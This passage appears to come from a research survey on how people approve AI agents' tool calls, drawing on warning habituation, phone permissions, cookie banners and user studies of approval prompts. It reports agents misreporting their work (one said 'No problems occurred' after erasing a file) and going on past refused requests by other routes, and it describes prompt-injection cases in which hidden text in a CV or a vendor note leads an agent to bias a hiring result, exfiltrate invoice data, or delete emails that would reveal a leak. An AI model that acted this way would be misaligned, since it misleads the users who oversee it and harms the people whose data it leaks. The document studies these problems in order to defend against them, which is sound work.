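Varying a warning's appearance is the only countermeasure in this section that researchers studied for weeks. Another approach is to direct the user's attention to the important part of the dialog, using what Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues call "attractors" in *Your Attention Please*. Some attractors only highlight a field, while others block the user from continuing until a delay has passed or the user has interacted with the text.

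In one experiment, people answered the same dialog many times before its contents changed to something important. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to a review by Vance and colleagues. Design features that drew people's attention and delayed their response made them two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), compared different amounts of repetition. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who noticed the change fell to a third with more repetition. With attractors that made people interact with the field, the decline wasn't statistically significant. That result is encouraging, although there may have been a smaller decline that the experiment couldn't detect.

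| Countermeasure | Result | How long researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the appearance | 76% of risky apps rejected, compared with 55% | Three weeks, with rejections still falling |
| Making the user interact with the key field | More people noticed a change, even after many repetitions | One session |
| Delaying the button | More people noticed a change | One session |
| Showing no warnings for a day | Attention partly recovered | Overnight, over five days |

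A delay gives people time to read, but they can spend it looking at something else. Varying the appearance of warnings takes some upkeep. The field experiment used 16 designs and changed the selection every four days. Varying the appearance could also make a fake prompt harder to spot, because users would no longer know what a genuine one looks like.

Unlike the other measures, reducing false alarms removes a good reason for ignoring warnings, as well as some of the repetition. None of these experiments measured how long that benefit lasts. But a host that stops asking about harmless calls also saves the user time, while the other measures make each prompt slower or more distracting.

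### Login approvals and number matching

Many companies protect sign-ins by sending a request to the employee's phone, which the employee approves with a tap. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger these requests over and over. In September 2022, an attacker did this to an Uber contractor. The first requests failed, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

When an agent repeats a refused request, the chance that the user will eventually approve it grows. If the user has a 5% chance of approving each request, the chance of at least one approval in 20 requests is 64%.

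With number matching, the user has to type a two-digit number from the sign-in page into the app on their phone instead of tapping to approve. When an attacker starts the sign-in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so a tired or distracted victim can't approve the request by reflex. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

Typing a number takes more attention than tapping, but the protection comes mainly from requiring a number the victim doesn't have, so it shouldn't wear off as people get used to the task. It can still fail if the attacker phones the victim, poses as IT support and reads out the number, or relays it through a fake sign-in page.

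The same number would do little for an agent's user because it only shows that the person approving a request also started the session, which is normally true even when an agent proposes something harmful. A closer equivalent would check the content of the call against what the user expects. Before sending the quarterly report, for example, the host could ask the user to name the recipients without showing them. If the user typed "Dana" but the call also included a blind copy to an outside address, the host would block it. This would be too slow for every email, and it wouldn't catch a harmful sentence in the message.

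Login systems can also limit how many requests they send, but the agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues tested for request flooding had no such limit.

### What carries over to agents

The students in the field experiment saw about 71 warnings over three weeks, with nights and weekends to recover. A developer could get that many agent prompts in an afternoon. The students' rate of decline may not apply to developers, but less time for recovery should make habituation worse.

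Harmful agent calls are also rarer than the risky permissions in the students' warnings. More than a third of those warnings listed one, so reading them was often useful. An agent's user may go weeks without seeing a call worth refusing, and could reasonably stop reading even if their attention never faded. Refusing was also easier for the students, who could pick another of the ten apps offered each day, while an agent's user may have no other way to finish the task.

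The students' warnings listed different permissions each time, but their rejections still fell when the layout stayed the same. New text in a familiar box evidently isn't enough to hold people's attention, so having a different command or message in each agent prompt may not be enough either. Agent prompts demand more thought, though, because the students only had to look for four known phrases. That could keep users engaged or make them give up sooner.

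The carry-over experiments suggest reserving a separate design for the few calls that a host should ask about every time. For a payment to a new recipient, the prompt could look different from routine prompts and require the user to type the amount. The host would have to use this design sparingly, because users would soon get used to it if it appeared for every file edit.

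## Phone permission prompts and cookie banners

Smartphones and European websites showed consent prompts long before AI agents did. On phones, the operating system's developer designs the prompt, and an app can only trigger it. On websites, the party that wants the user to agree usually provides the banner.

### From a list at installation to a prompt in use

Early versions of Android required users to consent to an app's permissions before installing it. The installation page listed every permission the app requested, out of 134 that Android 2.2 defined, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users about these lists and watched 25 other people install apps.

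In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The observations gave a similar result, with 4 of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge looking at the permission list. Another 10 knew about the list but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed it. Of the 10 who knew about it but didn't look, 3 said they used to read it.

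Respondents also understood permissions poorly, and only 8 of 302 correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The marking was strict, because some questions had several right answers and respondents had to select every one. About half of the answers included at least one correct choice. Android's layout also misled people, because it listed the permission to place phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many people thought this permission let an app charge their credit card (32%) as knew that it let the app make calls (35%).

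Felt and colleagues didn't regard the lists as a complete failure. About a fifth of the people they observed knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and nearly everyone read other users' reviews before installing an app, so a careful minority could warn the rest in reviews. An agent's user can't get such warnings about an individual tool call, because nobody else has seen it.

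Apple's iOS instead prompted users when an app first tried to use something sensitive, such as their location. Android adopted this approach in version 6.0. A prompt at that moment comes with some context. Someone who has just tapped "find restaurants near me" can guess why the app needs their location.

### How often apps use what they ask for

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to record every use of a permission and gave phones running it to 36 people for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests. Researchers had earlier judged 12 permissions sensitive enough to need a prompt, and apps made 213 requests an hour per person for those permissions. About three quarters of all requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly while the screen was off.

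Phones couldn't show a prompt every time an app accesses data, so iOS and newer versions of Android ask once and apply the answer whenever the same app requests the same kind of data. This makes prompts rare, but the answer also covers situations the user hasn't seen. For example, an app allowed to use the user's location to find a restaurant can keep reading it for advertising. People don't seem to anticipate this. In the experiment reported in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, seeing an app use data after a tap didn't lead people to expect it to use the data later in the background.

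At the end of the week, Wijesekera and colleagues showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when apps requested data. The participants said they would have blocked 35% of 423 requests. In about half of those cases, they thought the request was unrelated to the app's purpose. One person couldn't see why an alarm clock needed a location.

### How well the first answer predicts the rest

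Largely the same team then tested how often a remembered answer is right. For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), 131 people carried modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The researchers compared each person's answers with what three policies would have done:

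| Policy | Median agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Allow everything accepted at installation | 25% |
| Ask once for each app and permission, then remember | 85% |
| Predict with a learned model, after 12 prompts | 97% |

Asking once and reusing the answer worked much better than asking at installation, but not for everyone. Just over half of the participants allowed or refused almost everything, so their first answer predicted the rest 93% of the time. The others varied their answers with the circumstances, such as whether the app was visible, so their first answer predicted the rest only 64% of the time.

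The 85% is probably too high for real phones. Android could show its prompt when an app merely checked which location services the phone had, which reveals nothing, and then apply the user's answer without prompting again when the app read the location itself. The user would not know that the answer also covered this more sensitive request.

The learned model used other people's answers, the user's own early answers and the context of each request. Without any answers from the user, it was right only 67% of the time, so the user still had to answer some prompts. Wijesekera and colleagues also assumed that no app would try to fool the model. That assumption would be harder to defend for an agent that reads email from strangers.

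### What people refuse on their own phones

Both of those studies asked what people would have done, and a refusal blocked nothing. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded real decisions instead. They used advertisements to recruit 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who ran a monitoring app on their own phones for 30 days. The refusal rate was much lower:

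| Study | When people answered | Did refusing block anything? | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijesekera and colleagues, 2015 | Up to a week later, from screenshots | No | 35% of 423 |
| Wijesekera and colleagues, 2017 | Just after the request | No | 60% of 4,224 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | At the real prompt | Yes | 16.7% of 36,152 |

Refusing a real prompt can mean losing a feature the user was about to use, which probably explains part of the difference. The requests also differed. More than half of the questions in the 2017 study concerned the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, whereas the most common real prompts were for storage, location and the camera. People who let researchers monitor their phone for $10 may also be more relaxed about privacy than most. Still, a survey that asks people which agent actions they would refuse could overestimate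 refusals in the same way.

The 36,152 decisions amount to about 0.7 per person per day. At that rate, people seem to have given the prompts some thought. Their most common reasons for refusing were that they could grant the permission later, that they didn't use the feature, and that the app shouldn't need it. They refused 27% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12% of those they had expected. Cao and colleagues had no independent measure of which requests were harmful, so we can't tell from these results whether people refused the right ones.

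The study's data don't establish that explanations make people more likely to grant permissions. People refused 7.1% of requests when the app had explained itself first and 15.4% when it hadn't. But many apps explain a request in their own dialog with a "Not now" button, and if the user presses it, the app never triggers Android's prompt. The refusal rates leave out these cases. The researchers found 540 of them, compared with 1,804 explained requests that reached a decision. Counting all 540 as refusals would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. The true figure is unclear because some of the 540 may be the same person dismissing the same dialog repeatedly.

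Apps write the explanations for their own permission requests, so users could be misled if they rely on them. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect.

Users still misunderstood permissions when apps asked for them at the moment of use. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users and surveys of 1,559 people, found several common misunderstandings about what runtime permissions allow.

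### Grants for one occasion or one item

Later versions of Android let users grant apps narrower permissions. Android 10 added the option to share location only while the app is in use, and users chose it for two thirds of the location grants that Cao and colleagues recorded on that version. Across all permissions, people said they would have preferred a temporary grant 24% of the time. Android 11 introduced one-time grants for location, microphone and camera, which expire soon after the user leaves the app. Android also withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for several months.

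A system picker removes the need for a permission prompt. When the user taps "add photo" in a messaging app, the phone opens the photo library in a window the app can't access, and the app receives only the picture the user chooses. Choosing the picture gives consent, and because the user must choose one to finish the task, they can't click past this step without looking. Pickers don't cover everything, because apps also have legitimate uses for data that no tap triggers, such as a weather app updating itself, a point Wijesekera and colleagues make about a related design.

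When a user asks an agent to email the quarterly report, the agent's host could show a file picker. The user would select `report.pdf`, and the agent could read and attach only that file. A picker doesn't help if the user wants the agent to find the report, because the agent has to search files the user hasn't chosen. One-time grants are easier to adapt from phones to agents, and a host can end them when the task ends. A rule that permissions expire after months of disuse would rarely affect an agent in regular use, as with OAuth grants.

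### Why the phone model is hard to copy

Phone prompts work tolerably well because phones have a short, fixed list of things to protect. Android sorts its sensitive permissions into 11 groups, and "microphone" means the same in every app, so what a user learns from one prompt helps with the next. Agents have no such list because anyone who runs an MCP server can define new tools. A host could sort tools into a few kinds, such as "send" and "delete", but two calls of the same kind can differ in recipient or amount.

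A phone's operating system also enforces the user's answer, so an app without the microphone permission can't record. An agent's host can likewise refuse to pass on a tool call, but once it allows a shell command, only a sandbox limits what the command does. Even phones controlled access to a resource, such as GPS, better than access to the information it provides, such as location. In the 2015 study, apps mostly worked out the user's location from mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks, and the icon that warned of GPS use appeared for 0.04% of location requests.

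Phone prompts are rare, and this is the hardest condition to reproduce with AI agents. A coding agent can trigger more prompts in one task than a phone shows in a month. Phones show fewer prompts by reusing the user's first answer, which is acceptable because the permission exposes the same kind of data each time. If a host did the same for `send_email`, users would see fewer prompts but would no longer review each email's recipients and text.

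### When the website designs the banner

In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads cookies that its service doesn't strictly need, such as those that track visitors for advertising. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a box that is already ticked doesn't count. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Google was fined €150 million because people could see the option to refuse only after clicking through the banner's first screen.

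The law therefore regulates the design of consent requests, but websites still create their own. Many sites earn more from advertising when visitors accept tracking, so they have a reason to make accepting easy.

Small design choices in cookie banners have large effects. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banner designs on more than 80,000 visitors to a website. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of such research, three design choices that give visitors no information about the cookies had a relatively high impact on visitors' behavior: placing the banner at the lower left of the screen, reducing the choice to yes or no, and highlighting or preselecting the answer the site wanted.

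*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined ready-made cookie banners from the five main suppliers to British websites, covering the 10,000 most popular sites. In an experiment with a browser extension, people consented more often when the first screen had no button for refusing, the design that led to Google's fine.

Most sites seem to have used designs that get people to consent. Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020), in *Circumvention by design*, inspected 300 consent notices on news sites by hand and found that 297 used dark patterns, which are designs that steer or trick people into a choice. In 43% of the notices, refusing was harder than it needed to be, and 45% used tricks such as highlighting one option and hiding another. They judged whether each notice worked against the intent of the law, so the count doesn't show how many notices were illegal.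 The study is also six years old and covers only news sites, so today's banners may be better or worse.

A website's consent rate depends on its banner as well as its visitors, so it doesn't measure how many visitors want to be tracked.

### A preference set once in the browser

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data law that would move cookie consent from websites to the browser. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, browser makers would have to let people grant or refuse consent there, and websites would have to accept the automated signal. News media would be exempt, to protect their advertising income.

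Earlier signals of this kind failed because nobody had to obey them. More than 15 years ago, some browsers offered a "Do Not Track" setting, and the advertising industry ignored it, according to the German article *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage consent on a user's behalf, but a government regulation let websites ignore the services' signals. Regulators have so far certified one such service.

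Privacy signals have done better when they are legally binding. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, cites the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. Twelve US states require websites to honour it, and he says online advertising hasn't collapsed as a result. Kollnig works on such signals and wants Europe to adopt them, but he acknowledges that the American version covers only selling and sharing, so it threatens less advertising income than a signal against all tracking would.

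Google warned governments that browser-level consent would cause advertising revenue in the EU to collapse, and several member states worried about their news media. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that removes the browser signal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the position would instead exempt more cookies from consent, including those that measure audiences or keep a device secure. People would see fewer banners, but the remaining ones would still come from the websites.

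None of this is law yet. Talks with the European Parliament begin once it agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In early October the camps in Parliament were still far apart, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The browser signal could return only if Parliament insists on it. The Commission proposed changes to the EU's AI rules on the same day, but the EU adopted those as a separate law on 29 June 2026, and they don't affect cookie consent.

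Permission rules for agents have an advantage over these signals because the host can enforce them by refusing to send a tool call. Websites could ignore Do Not Track requests. If a user forbids emails to outsiders, the host can block those emails without relying on the mail server, as long as the host can tell who is an outsider.

### What an agent vendor gains from a yes

A company that sells an agent usually also designs its approval prompts, so in that respect it resembles the website more than the phone maker. But the website earns money from the tracking that visitors accept, while the agent vendor earns money when people keep using the agent. The vendor therefore wants tasks to finish with few interruptions, as does the user. It also risks its reputation if its agent deletes customers' files.

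Vendors' and users' interests differ over who bears the loss. If an agent leaks a mailbox, most of the harm falls on the user and the user's contacts, and the vendor can answer that the user approved the call. OpenAI responded similarly to PromptArmor about trusted folders, saying that the user had already accepted the risk. A vendor also gains when users grant broad access, because the agent can then do more and interrupt less. The vendor therefore has some reason to make "always allow" the easiest button to press, even where a one-time grant would serve the user better.

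The rules for cookie banners suggest some limits on the design of approval prompts. Refusing should take no more effort than approving and should be possible on the same screen. The prompt shouldn't preselect or highlight the broadest permission. A vendor that follows these rules would lose some approvals, but mainly those that users gave because of the layout.

The banner experiments also give reason to interpret approval rates cautiously. How often users reject an agent's prompts depends on the prompts' design as well as the users' judgement, and a vendor could lower the rejection rate by moving a button. Testing whether a new design changes how often people refuse harmful calls would tell the vendor more than the overall rate does.

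Having one party request permission and another design the prompt would do more than any rule about buttons. MCP already separates these roles for outside tools, since a server can propose a tool but the host writes the approval prompt. This separation doesn't help when one company makes both the model and the host, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. An operating system could provide the prompts for agents as it does for apps, but Google, Apple and Microsoft also have AI products to promote.

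## Whether users can judge what an action will do

A user can read a truthful prompt carefully and still approve something harmful, because the prompt may not contain enough information to judge the call. A short command can start a long script that the user can't see. The user may not understand the call's effect, or the call may be harmful only because of something the agent did several steps earlier. In the earlier formula, these cases lower *s* if the prompt omits the harmful part, and *r* if the prompt includes it but the user doesn't recognise it.

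### Short commands with hidden effects

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes this command. The `clean` step deletes only the `build` folder in one project, but deletes the source code and the project's history in the other. An approval prompt that showed only the command would be identical in both cases.

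The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but ran harmless code. They tested automated approvers, not people. Approvers that judged only the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their safe twins. The researchers' system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approver a report of what happened. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

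People would probably benefit from such a report too. In one example, the report showed that a script called `check-deps.py`, which sounded like a routine dependency check, had read a file where developers often keep passwords and had tried to contact outside addresses. Caper reduced 165 kilobytes of raw records to 3.4, which is still several hundred words, too long for most approval prompts. A trial run also can't show everything. Caper turns off network access during the run because it couldn't take back data that had left the sandbox, so it records attempted connections but not what would have followed.

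Opaque commands have contributed to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. Uninformative approval prompts were a contributing factor in 31 of the reports (11%). One such prompt asked the user to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

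The 11% doesn't measure how often prompts leave users uninformed, because people post about disasters rather than prompts that worked. In 80 of the reports, a contributing cause was users letting the agent act without asking them. The agent often couldn't have told the user what had happened either. In 68% of the reports where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, including one case where it reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

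### Effects the user doesn't recognise

A long command can also have a simple effect. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. A user who can't read shell scripts couldn't tell that it would change only one word. The prompt also had an option to skip approval in future for `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite other files too.

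A plain description of the command would solve this problem, because the command contains everything the user needs to know. It wouldn't help with `make clean`, since the host would have to inspect the Makefile or do a trial run to find out what the command deletes.

Sometimes the user also needs to know why an effect matters. An agent might propose `chmod 777 report.pdf`, which gives every account on the computer permission to read and change the file. The prompt "change the file's permissions to 777" would be accurate but useless to most people. They could judge the action if the prompt were worded "let anyone who uses this computer read and change the report".

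People new to agents may not know what to expect from one. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), none of the participants had used an agent before. Many were unsure what the agents could do, and some misunderstood when and why they had to take over. Users who know so little about what agents normally do will find it hard to spot an unusual request.

### When earlier steps make a call harmful

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, which leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

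The prompt for that call can be completely accurate. The user allowed the email tool, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unsurprising. The call is harmful because of where the file's contents came from and what the user said at the start. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which uses this example, calls this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call itself.

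The researchers designed an approval prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger for these cases. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact call, and states the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor. The user can open the events behind that statement. Trusted software records them, so the ledger doesn't depend on the agent's account.

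To connect the events, the software keeps a set of sources *L* for every file. When the agent writes a file *z* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the new file inherits all of their sources:

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₖ)

The raw invoices remain among the sources of `report.csv` even if the agent copies the file again under another name. But a legitimate file of totals would also have them among its sources, because the agent has to read the rows to add them up, so "Built from raw invoice rows" could describe either file. To tell the files apart, the user may have to open the linked event and see whether the agent copied the rows or only totalled them.

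### Testing the ledger with people

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful proposals, for 960 decisions in total:

| Interface | Unsafe proposals approved | Benign proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
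| The same, with the call's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organising those facts. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. They hadn't registered the analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The ledger may well be better than the log, but this study doesn't show that it is.

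The ledger plausibly has an advantage over the log because, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out, logs record events in order but don't organise them around the task the user delegated, so users have to work out the connections. The volunteers also decided faster with the ledger. But the ledger didn't help with violations that depended on several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

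A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. With the ledger, by contrast, users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly more closely than with the log.

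The volunteers always saw correct statements. In practice, the software has to find the violations itself. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice if the ledger's statement were wrong.

Outside the study, the ledger would also take more time for each unsafe approval it prevented, because real proposals are rarely harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and users perform as the volunteers did. Replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would add 16.9 seconds per decision, or 4.7 hours per 1,000 prompts. It would prevent about 0.31 unsafe approvals in that time, or one for every 15 hours of extra reading. Users would also refuse about 58 more harmless proposals per 1,000. That could be worthwhile for payments or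 confidential files, but not for every call an agent makes. Habituation would probably reduce the benefit further.

### Noticing deception by a compromised agent

The volunteers knew that their job was to judge proposals. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were concentrating on a task and had no particular reason to suspect the agent. Each of the 303 participants received three of nine scenarios in which an attacker had compromised an agent.

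In one scenario, hidden text in a CV led the agent to favour that candidate. In another, an AI travel agent added $10 to the price of a competing ride service. A medical agent reported a dangerously high depression score because somebody had tampered with the questionnaire. A mail agent sent personal information to an attacker and then deleted the emails that would have revealed it.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They also compared three warnings:

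| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside each of the agent's replies | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

The 8.6% applies only to participants who saw the disclaimer, although the paper's abstract presents it as the result for all participants. The overall figure was 14.1%. The paper also gives the size of the disclaimer group as 101 people in one place and 183 in another. In a separate comparison, it counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, perhaps because it includes anyone who noticed at least one of their three attacks. All of these figures are low, but they measure somewhat different things.

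Interrupting people helped most when they could easily check the output. When a cover letter contained an odd spelling, 40% of those who saw the alert noticed something, compared with 6.3% of those who saw the disclaimer. For the mail agent, which had deleted the evidence, the alert raised the share only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants who missed an attack said the warnings had made them trust the system more, because they took them as a sign that it was well protected.

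Technical expertise didn't help. Under the disclaimer, 6.8% of participants with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others, and the gap was similar for the other warnings. Li and colleagues conclude that experts can be more vulnerable because they check the quality of the agent's work and take its process for granted. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that expertise makes people worse is weak, because the gaps are only three to four percentage points and some of the groups were small. People who had rated themselves good at spotting an AI's errors noticed about as often as people who hadn't.

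None of these percentages can be used as a value for *r*, because no participant had to allow or refuse a tool call. With an approval prompt, the user at least knows there is a decision to make. For the mail agent, the prompt could also have shown the attacker's address before the email was sent. But in the CV scenario there is no call for a host to ask about, because the harm is a bad recommendation that the user then acts on. Of the three warnings, the interrupting alert is the most like an approval prompt, but it appeared only when something looked wrong, whereas most approval prompts are for ordinary calls.

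*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem without an attacker. In a controlled study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible symptoms. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The participants were judging finished work, but a developer deciding whether to approve a proposed file change has to make much the same judgement.

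### How developers decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they handle permission requests from agents. The researchers then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, although 62.6% sometimes doubted agents' claims about what they were doing. The interviews suggest that people mainly understand what they can observe, such as changed files and logs. One interviewee said they understood only the agent's output and not what happened "under the hood". Another said it was impossible to see what subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to work in parallel, were doing.

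Practitioners therefore rely on partial checks. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. About 32% looked at the file the request named, and 25% concentrated on the command or title. They were more careful with some requests than others:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow access with a clearly limited scope | 81.3% |
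| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less likely to allow deletion of files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

These rules are sensible for someone with limited time, but none would catch the invoice email. The request has one recipient and one attachment, it deletes nothing, and the user did ask for a report to be sent to the auditor. Checking the file name would only reassure the user. Nearly all users are comfortable with read-only access, but it is also risky because reading exposes an agent to prompt injections and confidential data.

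The study relied on participants' own reports of their behavior. The participants were volunteers, and some may have joined because they had strong opinions about permissions. The true share who read requests carefully is probably below 48%.

Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. That person couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach respected the refusals. This inability to tell is the failure that *h* describes in the formula. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid the agent to obtain a password by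 any means, instead of refusing one attempt to open the file that contains it.

### What a prompt should state

The evidence points to four things a user needs to know before approving a consequential call. For the dangerous build command and the invoice email, the prompts could state:

| | `make clean && make` | Send `report.csv` |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Deletes the source code and the project's history | Sends a copy of the raw invoice rows |
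| Recipient | Nobody | The auditor, outside the company |
| Can the user undo it? | Only from a backup | No |
| What the user asked for | Remove old build files and recompile | "Summary totals only" |

A tool call's effect is the hardest information to supply. A trial run or a record of where the data came from can reveal it, but neither method works for every call. When the effect is unknown, the prompt should state that, just as the ledger lists gaps in its evidence. A warning such as "This script can run any code, and its effects are unknown" at least tells the user not to treat the command as routine.

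Trusted rendering already shows the recipient if the call's arguments include it. A trial run of a shell command may reveal an address that isn't in the command text.

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether the user can reverse it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action, and how. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes five classes of reversibility, from R0 to R4, and software that by default prompts the user about every call in R2 to R4. The label has to be accurate for the particular installation, because "restorable from a saved copy" is correct only if something saves the copy. An action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. If an agent cancels a meeting by mistake, the user can send a new invitation, but a colleague may already have given up their train ticket.

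The host can quote the user's own words beside the call's effect so the user can judge whether the two match. This works well for a clear restriction such as "summary totals only", but less well for an ambiguous request such as the earlier "clean up old branches". In that case, the host could ask whether the user also meant the shared copies, because the answer would settle the later deletions too.

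The ledger showed the effect, the recipient and the user's request but not reversibility, so its study didn't test all four together.

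## Measured approval and detection rates

A host can record every answer to an approval prompt, so a vendor can easily count how often users approve. The detection rate, the share of harmful requests that users refuse, is much harder to measure because somebody has to judge which requests were harmful.

### What an approval rate leaves open

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company sees the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

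It doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may propose fewer unwanted calls, or the company may have changed how it counts. The figure also excludes users who turn prompts off. If the people who approve everything were the first to turn prompts off, the refusal rate among the remaining users should have risen.

Even a stable approval rate reveals little about vigilance. Let *b* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that users refuse. The overall refusal rate is then

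*R* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of prompts are harmful. In 1,000 prompts, a 3% refusal rate means 30 refusals, which could come from either of these users:

| | Catches every harmful call | Catches 13.6% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, out of 5 | 5 | 0.7 on average |
| Harmless prompts refused, out of 995 | 25 (2.5%) | 29.3 (2.9%) |
| Overall refusal rate | 3% | 3% |
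| Refusals that stopped something harmful | 1 in 6 | 1 in 44 |

The real share of harmful prompts is probably lower than 0.5%, because at that rate a developer who sees 100 prompts a day would get a harmful one every other day. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, the two users would refuse 2.99% and 3.00% of harmless prompts, and their refusal rates would be too close to tell them apart.

The approval rate would be more informative if harmful calls were common. If 10% of prompts were for harmful calls, users who refused 3% of all prompts could catch at most 30% of the harmful calls.

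Claude Code users reject plans (39%, as mentioned earlier) far more often than individual prompts, and independent logs are consistent with this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. The call that ends planning and starts the work made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. The logs may record a rejected plan as an interruption, in which case the two findings partly measure the same behaviour.

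### One dangerous prompt per tester

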